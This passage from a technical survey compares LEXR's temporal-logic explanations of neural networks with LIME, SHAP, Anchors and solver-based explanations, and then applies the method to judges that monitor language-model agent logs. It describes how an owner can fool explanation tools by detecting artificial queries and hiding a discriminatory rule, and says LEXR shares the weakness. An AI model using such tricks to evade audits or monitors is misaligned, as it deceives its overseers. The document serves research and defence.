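This study also directly tested whether smaller formulas are easier to understand. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols and a nesting depth of two to four. Neither measure significantly predicted whether an answer was correct, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex formulas. This is limited evidence about LEXR, because the study included no very short formulas such as F a, and other factors may have hidden an effect. But it does not support the idea that shortening a formula from 49 symbols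 to 17 makes people much better at checking it.

### Training, translation and example words

One response is to train people. The beginners in the finite-word study made fewer errors after a lecture, even though the researchers considered the later questions harder. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free online tutor built from the catalogue of misreadings. Each wrong option in its multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misreading, so the tutor can estimate which misreadings a learner has and choose further questions accordingly. After a mistake, it shows an example sequence on which the learner's answer fails, and the learner can step through it to see which subformulas are true at each point.

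By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake, which accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, was to assume a G that the formula did not contain. Finding out whether the tutor helps would require a comparison with untrained people. An explanation that requires a course in logic may suit an engineer who tests the network, but would hardly suit a person affected by its decisions.

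Participants in the capture-the-flag study saw some formulas as symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The tutor translates formulas into English automatically, using templates for common patterns, such as "Whenever … eventually …" for G(α → F β), and translating everything else operator by operator. It renders F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", and Prasad and colleagues admit that such sentences are confusing. LEXR's stranger formulas, such as the one of size eight for parentheses, would fall outside the templates, so a good translation would first have to find a simpler equivalent formula.

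Roy and Huang avoid the difficulty by never showing the teacher a formula. The teacher only labels sequences and answers questions in everyday language. This works when a person knows the rule and the program has to learn it. LEXR reverses the roles, so the person has to learn from the formula it produces.

Example words look more promising, because judging single words was the task that trained people did best. The remaining question is who should choose the examples. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) repeated the capture-the-flag experiment with 55 people and a simpler choice between "always wins" and "can lose". One group only answered the questions. Two other groups had to support each answer with plans that satisfied the formula, giving three winning plans for "always wins" or one losing plan for "can lose". One of these two groups also received feedback on whether its plans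 satisfied the formula.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 |
| Own examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Own examples with feedback | 67% | 40 |

These averages leave out eight people who gave up. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The differences in accuracy between the groups are not statistically significant, although the work took nearly twice as long. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans did not satisfy the formula. Even correct examples could mislead, because it is easy to find three winning plans for a formula that also permits losing ones. When the formula allowed a loss, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have submitted plans that satisfied it.

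Hurley and colleagues therefore suggest that software should find and show users the edge cases where a plan obeys the formula but violates their intention. In the finite-word study, Greenman and colleagues also recommend showing sequences that satisfy some but not all of a formula's conditions. Neither group has yet tested whether this improves people's judgement.

LEXR could produce such examples with little computation, because its user often has an expected formula in mind. Comparing the automata of the expected and returned formulas yields a shortest word on which they differ. For G(a → X b) and the certified G(a → X(c U b)), that word is *acb*. The user can see that the intended rule forbids *acb* without understanding either formula, and running the network once on this word shows whether the network or the explanation is wrong.

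## Comparison with statistical explanation methods

The most widely used explanation methods start from a single input and look for the parts of it that led to the network's prediction. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) and Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) all alter the input, run the network on the altered versions and summarize the results. Like LEXR, they need only the network's outputs.

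The word *cabc* shows how statistical explanations differ from a formula. Suppose one network, the adjacency network, accepts exactly the words that satisfy F(a ∧ X b), in which a *b* directly follows some *a*. Another, the occurrence network, accepts exactly the words that satisfy (F a) ∧ (F b), which contain both letters in any order. Both networks accept *cabc*, but only the occurrence network accepts *cbac*.

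### What LIME, SHAP and Anchors compute

LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. It switches letters of *cabc* off at random, puts a neutral letter in their place (here *c*), and records the network's output *f* on each resulting word. It then looks for a linear model *g* that predicts this output from which letters are still on. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write it, the aim is to minimize

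Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The sum is over the sampled words *z*, and the weight π(z) is larger for words closer to the input. Ω(g) is the number of non-zero coefficients in *g*, and penalizing this number keeps the model simple.

Switching letters of *cabc* off produces only four different words: *cabc*, *cacc*, *ccbc* and *cccc*. Both networks accept *cabc* and reject the other three. If all four words have equal weight, and the penalty Ω is left aside, the best linear model for either network is

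g = −1/4 + 1/2 · (*a* is on) + 1/2 · (*b* is on).

A user would conclude that *a* and *b* matter equally and that neither occurrence of *c* matters. Another choice of π may change the coefficients, but in the same way for both networks.

SHAP takes its coefficients from cooperative game theory. The letters are the players, and v(S) is the network's expected output when the letters in the set *S* stay on and replacements fill the other places. For an input with *n* letters, the Shapley value of letter *i* is

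φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. This is the letter's average contribution when someone switches the letters on one at a time in random order. In *cabc*, the output jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as both *a* and *b* are on. Each of them is the later one in half of all orders, so each has the value 1/2, and each *c* has the value 0. This holds for both networks. Shapley values depend only on the inputs that switching can produce, as *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out, and on those four words the networks agree.

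In practice, SHAP draws the replacements from background data. If these are uniformly random letters from *a*, *b* and *c*, the values no longer coincide:

| Letter of *cabc* | Both networks, *c* as replacement | Adjacency network, random replacements | Occurrence network, random replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* (first) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| *a* | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
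| *c* (last) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

The values in each column add up to the output for *cabc* minus the average output. The adjacency network accepts 26 of the 81 four-letter words and the occurrence network accepts 50, so their columns add up to different totals, 0.68 and 0.38. A reader could not tell from these numbers that letter order matters to the adjacency network.

The choice of background data can reverse the sign of a Shapley value. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the model x₁ − x₂² at x₂ = 4. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if its background values are uniform between 2 and 5, and +12 if they are uniform between 2 and 8, although raising x₂ lowers the output in both cases.

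Anchors returns a rule instead of numbers. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues) defines an anchor as a set of conditions that the input meets, such that the network gives the same verdict on at least a share τ of all inputs that meet them. The share for a given rule is its precision. For *cabc*, the rule "the second letter is *a* and the third is *b*" has a precision of 100% for both networks, since every such word contains *ab*. If the other letters are random, the shorter rule "the second letter is *a*" has a precision of 44% for the adjacency network and 70% for the occurrence network. Both are below the default threshold of 95%, so both networks get the same two-letter anchor.

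### What a formula adds and what it leaves out

LEXR describes the language a network accepts instead of its decision on a single word. The two networks here disagree on 27% of uniformly random ten-symbol words, so no formula can agree with both on at least 95% of them. In Ghosh and Neider's experiments, LEXR recovered the formula for each language from a trained LSTM. Either formula determines whether *cbac* is accepted, which the attributions and the anchor do not.

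A formula also covers more of the words a network accepts than an anchor does. The anchor on the two middle letters applies to 9 of the 81 four-letter words. The other 17 words that the adjacency network accepts, and the other 41 that the occurrence network accepts, would need other anchors.

LIME, SHAP and Anchors can also produce local explanations by running on the formula in place of the network. The results will match the network's if the formula classifies the words involved as the network does. A certificate does not ensure that, since the words close to a particular input may be rare in the test distribution. In that case it is better to run the local method on the network itself.

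Formulas also leave out information. A word either satisfies F(a ∧ X b) or does not, and the formula doesn't rank the letters by importance. Most acceptors compute a score before they decide, but LEXR treats a word accepted with a score of 0.51 the same as one accepted with 0.99. SHAP can divide the score among the letters and so show which ones brought a borderline word over the threshold.

A formula also doesn't describe the computation inside the network. Two networks with the same language have the same explanations, even if one stores the previous letter and the other has memorized a long list of patterns. LIME, SHAP and Anchors have the same limitation, because they also use only the network's outputs.

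### What the guarantees of LEXR and Anchors bound

LEXR's certificate is statistical because only the random test connects the formula to the network, so calling LEXR a formal method and the others statistical would be misleading.

Anchors has a guarantee of much the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the anchor it returns has precision at least τ. It chooses among candidate rules by solving a multi-armed bandit problem, where the goal is to find the best of several options with few samples. It therefore spends most of its samples on the rules that are hardest to tell apart.

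LEXR bounds the share of all test words on which the formula and the network disagree. Among inputs that satisfy the rule, Anchors bounds the share that the network classifies differently from the input being explained, but it gives no guarantee for inputs that don't satisfy the rule.

Which guarantee is stronger depends on whether wrong acceptances or missed words matter more. If a formula accepts 10% of the test words and its error is just under 5%, almost half of those acceptances can be wrong, whereas an anchor that applies to the same 10% with a precision of 95% can be wrong on only one in twenty. But the anchor may miss nearly everything else that the network accepts, while the words the formula misses make up at most 5% of the distribution.

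LIME has nothing comparable to a PAC guarantee, because nothing limits how badly its linear model may fit. SHAP's theory guarantees properties of how the network's output is divided among the letters, for example that the values add up and that two letters with the same effect get the same value. These properties do not limit the error when the values are used to predict the network's behaviour.

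### Checking the precision of anchors

Narodytska and colleagues tested whether anchors are as precise as the tool reports. They trained binarized networks with about 25 neurons per layer on three data sets about people, and translated both the network and the anchor into propositional formulas. The true precision is then the number of inputs that satisfy the anchor and get the same verdict, divided by the number that satisfy the anchor.

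Counting the solutions of a large formula exactly is infeasible, so they used an approximate model counter, whose error in practice is around 4%. They computed anchors for 300 inputs from each data set, with τ = 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The average gap between the reported and the counted precision was:

| Data set | Prediction | Gap, all inputs | Gap, inputs near the original |
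|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | whether a loan is granted | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | whether a released prisoner reoffends | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | whether a person earns over $50,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

"Near" here means that an input differs from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor. Even for these inputs, anchors with a reported precision of 0.99 have a precision of roughly 0.8 on two of the data sets.

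The gap could arise even if the guarantee of Anchors holds, because model counting gives every combination of feature values the same weight, including combinations that hardly occur among real people. If Anchors samples from a distribution closer to the data, its precision can be 0.99 there and much lower under uniform counting. The 0.99 is then accurate but covers less than a reader would assume. LEXR's ε depends on the test distribution in the same way.

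### Hiding a rule from LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues exploited the way LIME and SHAP choose samples. Both methods query the network on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. An owner who wants to hide a discriminatory rule can train a detector to tell the two apart, then deploy a classifier that applies the discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to all others.

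In their experiments the hidden rule used only race or gender, and the harmless rule used a single unrelated feature. They counted how often the sensitive feature lost its place as the most important one:

| Data set | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk scores of defendants) | race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% |

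SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the harmless rule combined two features, the attack succeeded on only 67% of the COMPAS inputs and 71% of those from Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that its values add up, which spreads them over several features. The combined classifier built to fool SHAP also agreed with the discriminatory rule on only 75% to 91% of real test inputs, while the one built to fool LIME agreed on all of them.

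LEXR is vulnerable to the same attack because its verifier also labels artificial words. A network could follow one rule on random strings and another on real messages, and LEXR would then return a correct certificate for the rule on random strings. The user's best protection is to test the formula on words from actual use.

### Sampling under constraints

In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues present CLIME, a tool that lets the user describe the inputs of interest with a propositional formula, which plays much the same role as a region in LEXR. CLIME samples almost uniformly from the formula's solutions and, like LIME, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on these samples.

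CLIME also estimates the linear model's fidelity, which is the share of inputs in the chosen set on which the model and the network give the same output. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true share. This is more informative than LEXR's test, which either passes or returns a counterexample. If the fidelity is below a threshold set by the user, the procedure stops early and reports only that, since a precise estimate for a bad explanation would take many samples and be of no use. On 150 problems from the study of anchors, this method was on average 7.5 times faster than model counting, and it does not need the network as a formula.

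A user can narrow the constraint until a simple explanation fits. For models that predict whether a bank's client will subscribe to a deposit, the linear explanations had a fidelity of 0.90 without constraints. With rules that keep the data consistent, such as "a client with no earlier contact has no date of last contact", it was 0.89. Restricting the inputs to clients the bank had never contacted raised it to 0.98. Without this restriction, the explanations for these clients often cited the date and outcome of earlier contacts that had never happened.

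Constraints also exposed Slack and colleagues' attack. The attack's detector has trouble recognizing artificial inputs that differ from real ones in only a few features, so Shrotri and colleagues limited the samples to inputs that differ in at most *h* features from the input being explained and its nearest neighbours. On data about reoffending, race ranked first in 60% of explanations at *h* = 2, while the harmless feature almost always ranked first from *h* = 5 upwards. Unconstrained LIME ranked the harmless feature first in all 200 cases. For an honest classifier, the ranking hardly changed with *h*.

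An explanation can have high fidelity without capturing the network's rule. On the four words that come from switching off letters of *cabc*, the linear model above exceeds one half exactly when the network accepts, so its fidelity is 100% for both networks. A better constraint would sample the twelve rearrangements of *cabc*, which distinguish the networks because the occurrence network accepts all twelve and the adjacency network accepts only *abcc*, *cabc* and *ccab*. But a user would have to suspect that order matters before choosing this constraint, whereas LEXR's random words vary the order anyway.

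### The dispute over Shapley values

Since 2023 a group around Joao Marques-Silva has argued that SHAP's scores can mislead even when a program computes them exactly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, summarize the case with several small models. One has two features that are 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. The input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the output is 1. Fixing x₁ alone guarantees this output, and fixing x₂ alone does not. The expected outputs are:

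| Features that stay fixed | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

Fixing x₁ first raises the expected output by 1/4, and fixing it after x₂ lowers it by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x₂ first raises the expected output by 1/2, and fixing it after x₁ changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 1/4. x₂ therefore gets all the credit, even though x₁ determines the output.

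One of several defences that the critics report and answer is that Shapley values and guarantees measure different kinds of importance, so a conflict between them is no flaw. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that advocates had justified the method by the promise that a feature without influence gets a score of 0. This reply is only partly convincing, because the promise does not imply that a score of 0 means no influence, and x₂ does influence the model whenever x₁ is 0. Both sides calculate correctly but disagree about what "important" means. Still, many users surely read a score of 0 as "this feature did not matter", and for x₁ that reading is wrong.

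Létoffé and colleagues also construct models on real-valued inputs, including a continuous one whose output cannot change abruptly, and x₁ still gets a score of 0. These artificial examples prove that the problem can occur in smooth models as well as in those with a handful of discrete values, but they don't show how often it occurs in trained networks.

The remaining defence of SHAP is that it works in practice. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work that keeps SHAP because of its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and that researchers ought to reassess the main conclusions drawn with SHAP. Some critics outside the group take a middle position. According to *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), SHAP provably does the right thing for models that add up the effects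 of single features, but for complex models its scores average over so many terms that little meaning is left. The adjacency network is complex in this sense, since neither letter has any effect without the other.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that NeurIPS, the conference that had published SHAP, rejected the paper, and it recommends the public reviews to readers. The critics have since moved from rejecting Shapley values to repairing them. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps Shapley's formula but applies it to a new game, in which v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then gets the value 1 and x₂ gets 0.

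Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and from their repaired version of it on eleven data sets. The average overlap between the top-ranked features, where 1 means identical and 0 means no agreement, was 0.84 on Iris, 0.41 on a spam data set and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is fair for the digits but not for Iris. For complex models, the repaired version checks its guarantees only on a sample of inputs, so its scores are not proofs about the network either.

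The repair does not change the scores for *cabc*. For both networks, a set of letters guarantees acceptance exactly when it contains the *a* and the *b*, so each of these letters again gets 1/2. The problem there is that one number for each of the four positions cannot express a condition on order.

### Exact explanations from a solver

An abductive explanation is an anchor with a precision of exactly 100%. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines it as a set of features such that every input that shares their values gets the same prediction, and removing any feature would break this guarantee. A solver with access to all the weights proves the guarantee.

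The algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. Each time, it asks the solver whether some input agrees with the remaining features but gets a different prediction. For the adjacency network and *cabc*:

1. Without the first letter, every word of the form *?abc* is still accepted, so the algorithm drops that letter.
2. Without the second letter, the solver finds *ccbc*, which the network rejects, so the *a* stays.
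3. Without the third letter, the solver finds *cacc*, so the *b* stays.
4. Without the last letter, every word of the form *?ab?* is accepted, so the algorithm drops it.

The result is the *a* and the *b* in their positions. The occurrence network gives the same result, so even a proof does not distinguish the two networks. The proof also covers only four-letter words, because the features are positions in a word of fixed length.

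The solver needs the network expressed as a set of constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming, in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Most neurons in their networks compute max(s, 0), where *s* is a weighted sum of inputs. They write s = y − t, where *y* and *t* are at least 0, and add a variable *z* that is 0 or 1. If *z* = 1, then *y* must be 0, and if *z* = 0, then *t* must be 0. Either way, *y* equals the neuron's output.

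An input can have several minimal explanations. For *abab* and the adjacency network, either the first two letters or the last two suffice, and the algorithm returns the last two if it tries to drop letters starting from the left. Ignatiev and colleagues saw the same effect in images of digits. When they dropped pixels starting from the top left, the explanation was the bottom of the picture, which is logically correct but gives a viewer little idea of why the network classified the image as a 1.

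A minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. Finding a minimal one takes one solver call per feature, but finding the smallest can take exponentially many. In the 2019 experiments, the networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On data sets with 9 to 32 features, finding a minimal explanation took a fraction of a second, and the explanation contained on average 60% of the features. For 784-pixel images of two digits, it took about 53 seconds, and the explanation contained 64% of the pixels. No search for a smallest explanation of an image finished within an hour.

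Newer methods handle larger networks by letting the features outside the explanation vary only a little. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) merges neurons that behave alike to form a much smaller network, whose outputs are intervals that contain the original outputs. Any set of features that guarantees the prediction for the small network also guarantees it for the original. If the resulting explanation is too large, the method enlarges the small network step by step. Bassan and colleagues also found that, in most cases they checked, the features chosen by heuristic methods did not guarantee the prediction.

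*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) drops many features at once. Dropping two features together can change the prediction even when dropping either one alone cannot. For example, the adjacency network still accepts *abab* if either the first or the third letter changes, but it rejects *cbcb*, where both have changed. FAME therefore computes an upper limit on how much each feature could help a competing class, and drops a group only if the sum of these limits is too small to change the prediction.

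For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image and kept 322 features on average, while VERIX+, the best earlier method, took 185 seconds and kept 338. VERIX+ guarantees that no single feature can be removed from its sets. FAME's quick version does not, but its sets were still smaller, because a set from which no single feature can be removed is not necessarily the smallest possible. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image classifier, on small colour photographs.

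These guarantees are narrower than those in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2019 work, which let the pixels outside the explanation take any value. In the traffic-sign experiments, those pixels could change by at most 0.01. This kind of limit is meaningless for words, since a letter cannot change by one per cent. The closest equivalent would be a limit on the number of changed letters.

### Relaxing the guarantee

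An explanation can also be smaller if it only has to keep the prediction the same with probability at least τ when the other features are random. This is the precision condition of Anchors. At τ = 0.7, the *a* alone is enough for the occurrence network on *cabc*, while the adjacency network still needs both letters. The two explanations now differ, but the difference again reflects how often each network accepts random words, not the order of the letters. For binarized networks, the model counting method of Narodytska and colleagues can check the precision condition directly.

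Létoffé and colleagues describe another relaxation, in which a set of features counts as an explanation if every sampled input that shares their values gets the same prediction. A program can check this in polynomial time without access to the weights. If the sample consists of 60 new random words that share the fixed letters, and all get the same verdict, the precision is above 95% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a single test of a formula. This applies to one set chosen in advance. A search that tries many sets needs larger tests, as LEXR's loop does.

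### What a user can check afterwards

The methods also differ in how a user can check an explanation. A user can rerun LIME or SHAP with other samples to see whether the scores are stable, test an anchor on new inputs that satisfy its conditions, and confirm an abductive explanation with another solver.

We can test a formula in the same way, and also compare it exactly with a specification by converting both to automata. For example, if the specification is (F a) ∧ (F b) and LEXR returns F(a ∧ X b), a program can prove that every word satisfying the returned formula meets the specification, and find *ba* as a word that the specification allows and the formula excludes. The proof holds for the network only up to the error ε.

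| Method | Scope | Guarantee | Access needed | Cost | What a user can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | neighbourhood of one input | none on the fit | outputs | runs on sampled inputs, one linear fit | whether the coefficients are stable under new samples |
| CLIME | inputs that satisfy a constraint | fidelity known within a factor of 1 ± ε, with probability at least 1 − δ | outputs | as for LIME, plus constrained sampling | fidelity under a narrower constraint |
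| SHAP | one input, relative to a background | values add up and treat equal features equally | outputs | 2ⁿ sets for exact values of *n* features; the approximation took about 280 s per digit image | whether the values change with the background |
| Anchors | inputs that satisfy a rule | precision at least τ, with probability at least 1 − δ | outputs | runs on samples for each candidate rule | precision on new inputs that satisfy the rule |
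| Abductive explanation | inputs that share the chosen values, often only within a small distance | same prediction on every such input | all weights | one solver call per feature, or fewer with grouping; 7 s to 185 s per traffic sign | the proof, with another solver |
| LEXR | all words, or those in a region | error below ε over all test words, with probability at least 1 − δ | outputs | one solver search per round; 16 s for a formula of size five, over 400 s for size eight | error on new words, and exact equivalence with a specification |

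## Applying the method to current language models and agents

Ghosh and Neider ran LEXR on LSTMs with roughly two thousand weights, while current language models have billions or more. The verifier needs only the model's answers, so the number of words it draws does not depend on the model's size. With ε = δ = 0.01, it draws 530 words in the first round and about 8,400 over ten rounds. Without parallel runs, ten rounds take less than five hours at two seconds per word, but 1,400 hours if each word requires an agent to work on a task for ten minutes.

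Choosing the words carefully saves many runs during the search. In a delivery robot example, Roy and Huang's learner found the rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) from 20 labelled sequences, or 16 with a hint. A random test at the end would still need 461 runs for ε = δ = 0.01.

The learner never runs the network, so its cost depends on the size of the formula, the number of symbols and the length of the counterexamples. Language models tend to increase all three:

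- Bathie and colleagues report that Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas of size greater than 15, which leaves little room for complicated behaviour.
- Over three symbols there are nine formulas of the form G(p → X q), and over 42 symbols there are 1,764. A model's own tokens cannot serve as symbols at all. With 100,000 of them, Neider and Gavran's encoding needs about five billion clauses just to stop one node from having two labels.
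- A counterexample of 100 steps can make the constraints for U a thousand times as long as one of ten steps.

### A rule about tool calls

Suppose that an agent edits files for a user and that a second language model, the judge, reads the log of each run and approves or flags it. Each step of the log is a *read*, a *write* or an *ask*, where *ask* means that the agent puts a question to the user. The judge is then an acceptor for words over three symbols, and LEXR might return

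G(write → X ask).

According to this formula, the judge approves a log if and only if a question immediately follows every write. With ε = δ = 0.01, LEXR had at least a 99% chance of returning a formula that differs from the judge on fewer than 1% of the logs in the test distribution.

The formula puts the question after the write, so *write ask* satisfies it and *ask write* does not. An agent that asks for permission first would follow (¬write) ∧ G((X write) → ask). A user who skims the certified formula could easily miss the difference in order. The formula also leaves out what the agent wrote, what it asked and whether the user agreed. If writes are rare in the test logs, the formula ⊤, which accepts every sequence, can pass regardless of how the judge treats writes.

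The certificate covers the judge that accepts or rejects logs, not the agent that produces them. If an agent's logs satisfy the rule on 461 random tasks, then with 99% confidence the agent breaks the rule on fewer than 1% of tasks. But every log also satisfies the trivial formula ⊤, so a learner that sees only the agent's logs has no reason to return a longer formula. L* has a similar difficulty because it relies on membership and equivalence queries, and *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a conversational agent does not answer them.

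### Turning text into propositions

Real logs consist of commands, tool output and messages, so a program must first map each step to a symbol. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) wrote the mapping rules by hand for each of twelve public data sets in *Automata from Agent Traces*. The rules use the name of the tool if the log records one, and otherwise an action tag or a command. This gave 6 to 42 symbols per data set.

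*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this step. The model proposes categories for the actions and results in a set of logs, merges those that mean the same, and then labels every step. *ATLAS* also stores the most frequent concrete commands for each category. LEXR would need such a list because its verifier draws words and has to turn them into logs that the judge can read.

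*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) measured how accurately six language models from 2024 and 2025 determine which propositions hold at each step. Accuracy was 0.87 to 0.99 in a cooking game and 0.98 to 0.99 in simulated science experiments, but only 0.77 to 0.79 in a logistics task. Larger models did not help in the logistics task, where GPT-4.1 reached 0.78 and a model with seven billion weights reached 0.77.

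Labelling errors add up over a log. A labeller that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, labels a 20-step log without a mistake 67% of the time and a 100-step log 13% of the time. Many mistakes don't change the formula's result, but a single *write* labelled *read* can hide a violation. LEXR's proof still works if the labeller and formula are tested together as a single classifier. The certificate then covers only the steps that the labeller marks as writes, though a reader will assume it covers all writes.

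Even correct labels can be impossible for a formula to fit. Suppose one run saves a temporary file and then asks a question, while another overwrites a customer's records and then asks a question. Both logs become *write ask*. If the judge approves the first run and flags the second, the same word has both labels, and no formula can match both. Splitting *write* into two symbols removes the conflict but enlarges the alphabet.

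Alamdari and colleagues use the labels to check formulas that people supply. Their program, TRAC, rewrites each formula step by step, as Roy and Huang's search does. Their proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct assumes a perfect labeller. But even with small, imperfect labellers, TRAC detected violations more reliably than the largest models did when they judged whole logs by themselves.

They also gave the models artificial logs and asked whether event A occurs and is later followed by event B. Small models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell to near chance at longer distances. The strongest models stayed accurate on this rule, but their accuracy fell in the same way on a more complicated one. A judge like this applies its rule correctly to short logs but not to long ones, so the formula that LEXR certifies would depend on the length of the test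 logs.

A robot's state needs less interpretation because it is already a list of numbers. *ILCL* (2025) learns temporal constraints from demonstrations and builds its formulas from comparisons between one of these numbers and a constant. Such constants bring back pacX's termination problem.

### Answers that vary from run to run

A language model usually chooses each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can lead to different behaviour. *AgentLTL* (2026), which uses temporal logic to check tool calls, describes an agent that answers questions about code. In one run the agent searched and read files before answering, and in another, with an identical prompt, it gave the same answer without looking anything up. A rule that requires the agent to read files before answering holds for the first run and fails for the second.

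No formula can fully match a judge that varies in this way. Suppose the judge has a 30% probability of approving one test log in every ten and is consistent on the rest. The best formula rejects the uncertain logs and still disagrees with 3% of the judge's answers, so no formula can achieve an ε of 0.01. Taking the majority of five answers lowers the 3% to 1.6%, but needs five times as many queries. Repeated queries can also give the learner contradictory labels, which only a learner that tolerates errors can handle.

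Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, put the probability into the formula instead. In their example, a simulated robot should fetch coffee and bring it to an office without touching a decoration, and part of the floor is slippery. A suitable formula is

P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9[G ¬decoration],

which requires each condition to hold with a probability of at least 0.9. Their program, PriTL, learns such formulas from whole policies marked as desirable or undesirable. It lists LTL formulas by size, calculates the probability of each one under every policy, and looks for a threshold that separates the two groups. If no single formula does this, it combines several, much as BOLT does.

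PriTL works on policies expressed as Markov chains, which are sets of states with known probabilities of moving from one to another. For a language model agent, someone would have to estimate the chain from logs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do this with an algorithm that merges points in the logs if their continuations are similar. They recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 machines and built one chain per machine. The probabilities are rough with so few runs. If a step occurs in six of the 20, its true probability is somewhere between 12% and 54%, with 95% confidence.

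### The lack of a standard test distribution

Researchers already certify language models with random tests like LEXR's. *Lumos* (2025) describes how they draw independent prompts from a chosen distribution and compute a confidence interval from the number of good answers.

There is no agreed distribution over prompts or agent tasks, so the result depends on the distribution each team chooses. *BEAVER* (2025) drew 300 prompts per task and certified, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the contexts in its privacy task are risky for each of five models. Those contexts were designed to be adversarial, so the figure does not estimate the risk in ordinary use.

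Uniformly random words would be a poor choice for the judge of file-editing logs. Only 5,741 of the 59,049 words of ten symbols satisfy G(write → X ask), and many of the others contain strings of writes that a working agent would hardly produce. Logs from actual use are more relevant, but the certificate then applies only to that use. The certificates in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) require that the weights of the model that produces the answers, its way of choosing tokens, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. A change that alters the distribution requires a new calculation.

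That method's bound covers all candidate judges at once, so a user can pick one after seeing the sample, whereas LEXR draws new words for every formula. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with judges that make mistakes by using calibration data with human labels, so any bias in those labels carries over to its certificates.

### Descriptions learned from logs

Cho and colleagues build an automaton with a start state and one further state per symbol. It can move from one symbol to another if the second directly follows the first somewhere in the logs, though most pairs that occur only once are excluded. If *ask* is the only step that follows *write*, the automaton enforces G(write → X ask), except that a log may end in *write*. But its state records only the last step. An automaton built from many copies of *read ask write* and *ask read write* would also accept *ask write*, in which the agent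 never reads.

The automata had 7 to 43 states and could follow, on average, at least 99.7% of the steps in new logs. On the eight data sets with real logs and success labels, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled logs. Cho and colleagues also calculate how many logs are enough, using reasoning similar to Valiant's for the urn. For a coding agent with 51 kinds of move, each occurring in at least 1% of logs, 693 logs give a 95% chance of seeing every kind.

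Knowing whether a log fit the automaton did not help predict task success. Measures of how unusual each step was predicted it much better. On the data set where they worked best, a failed run scored as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time.

One automaton built from the logs of four language models fit each model's logs perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the automaton's structure more than the model does. The perfect fit is weak evidence for this, since the automaton includes the moves of all four models by construction. Automata built separately for each model provide stronger evidence, because they shared 80% to 92% of their moves. If the conclusion is right, a rule learned from an agent's logs largely describes the software around the model.

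Learning a formula that separates good logs from bad ones requires examples of both. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines safety rules with logic programming, using 191 logs of code execution (91 unsafe) and 100 logs of household tasks (52 unsafe). People labelled the logs, so the rules capture human judgement rather than the agent's habits. The code logs average only 1.4 steps, so they contain almost no sequence of events for a temporal operator to describe.

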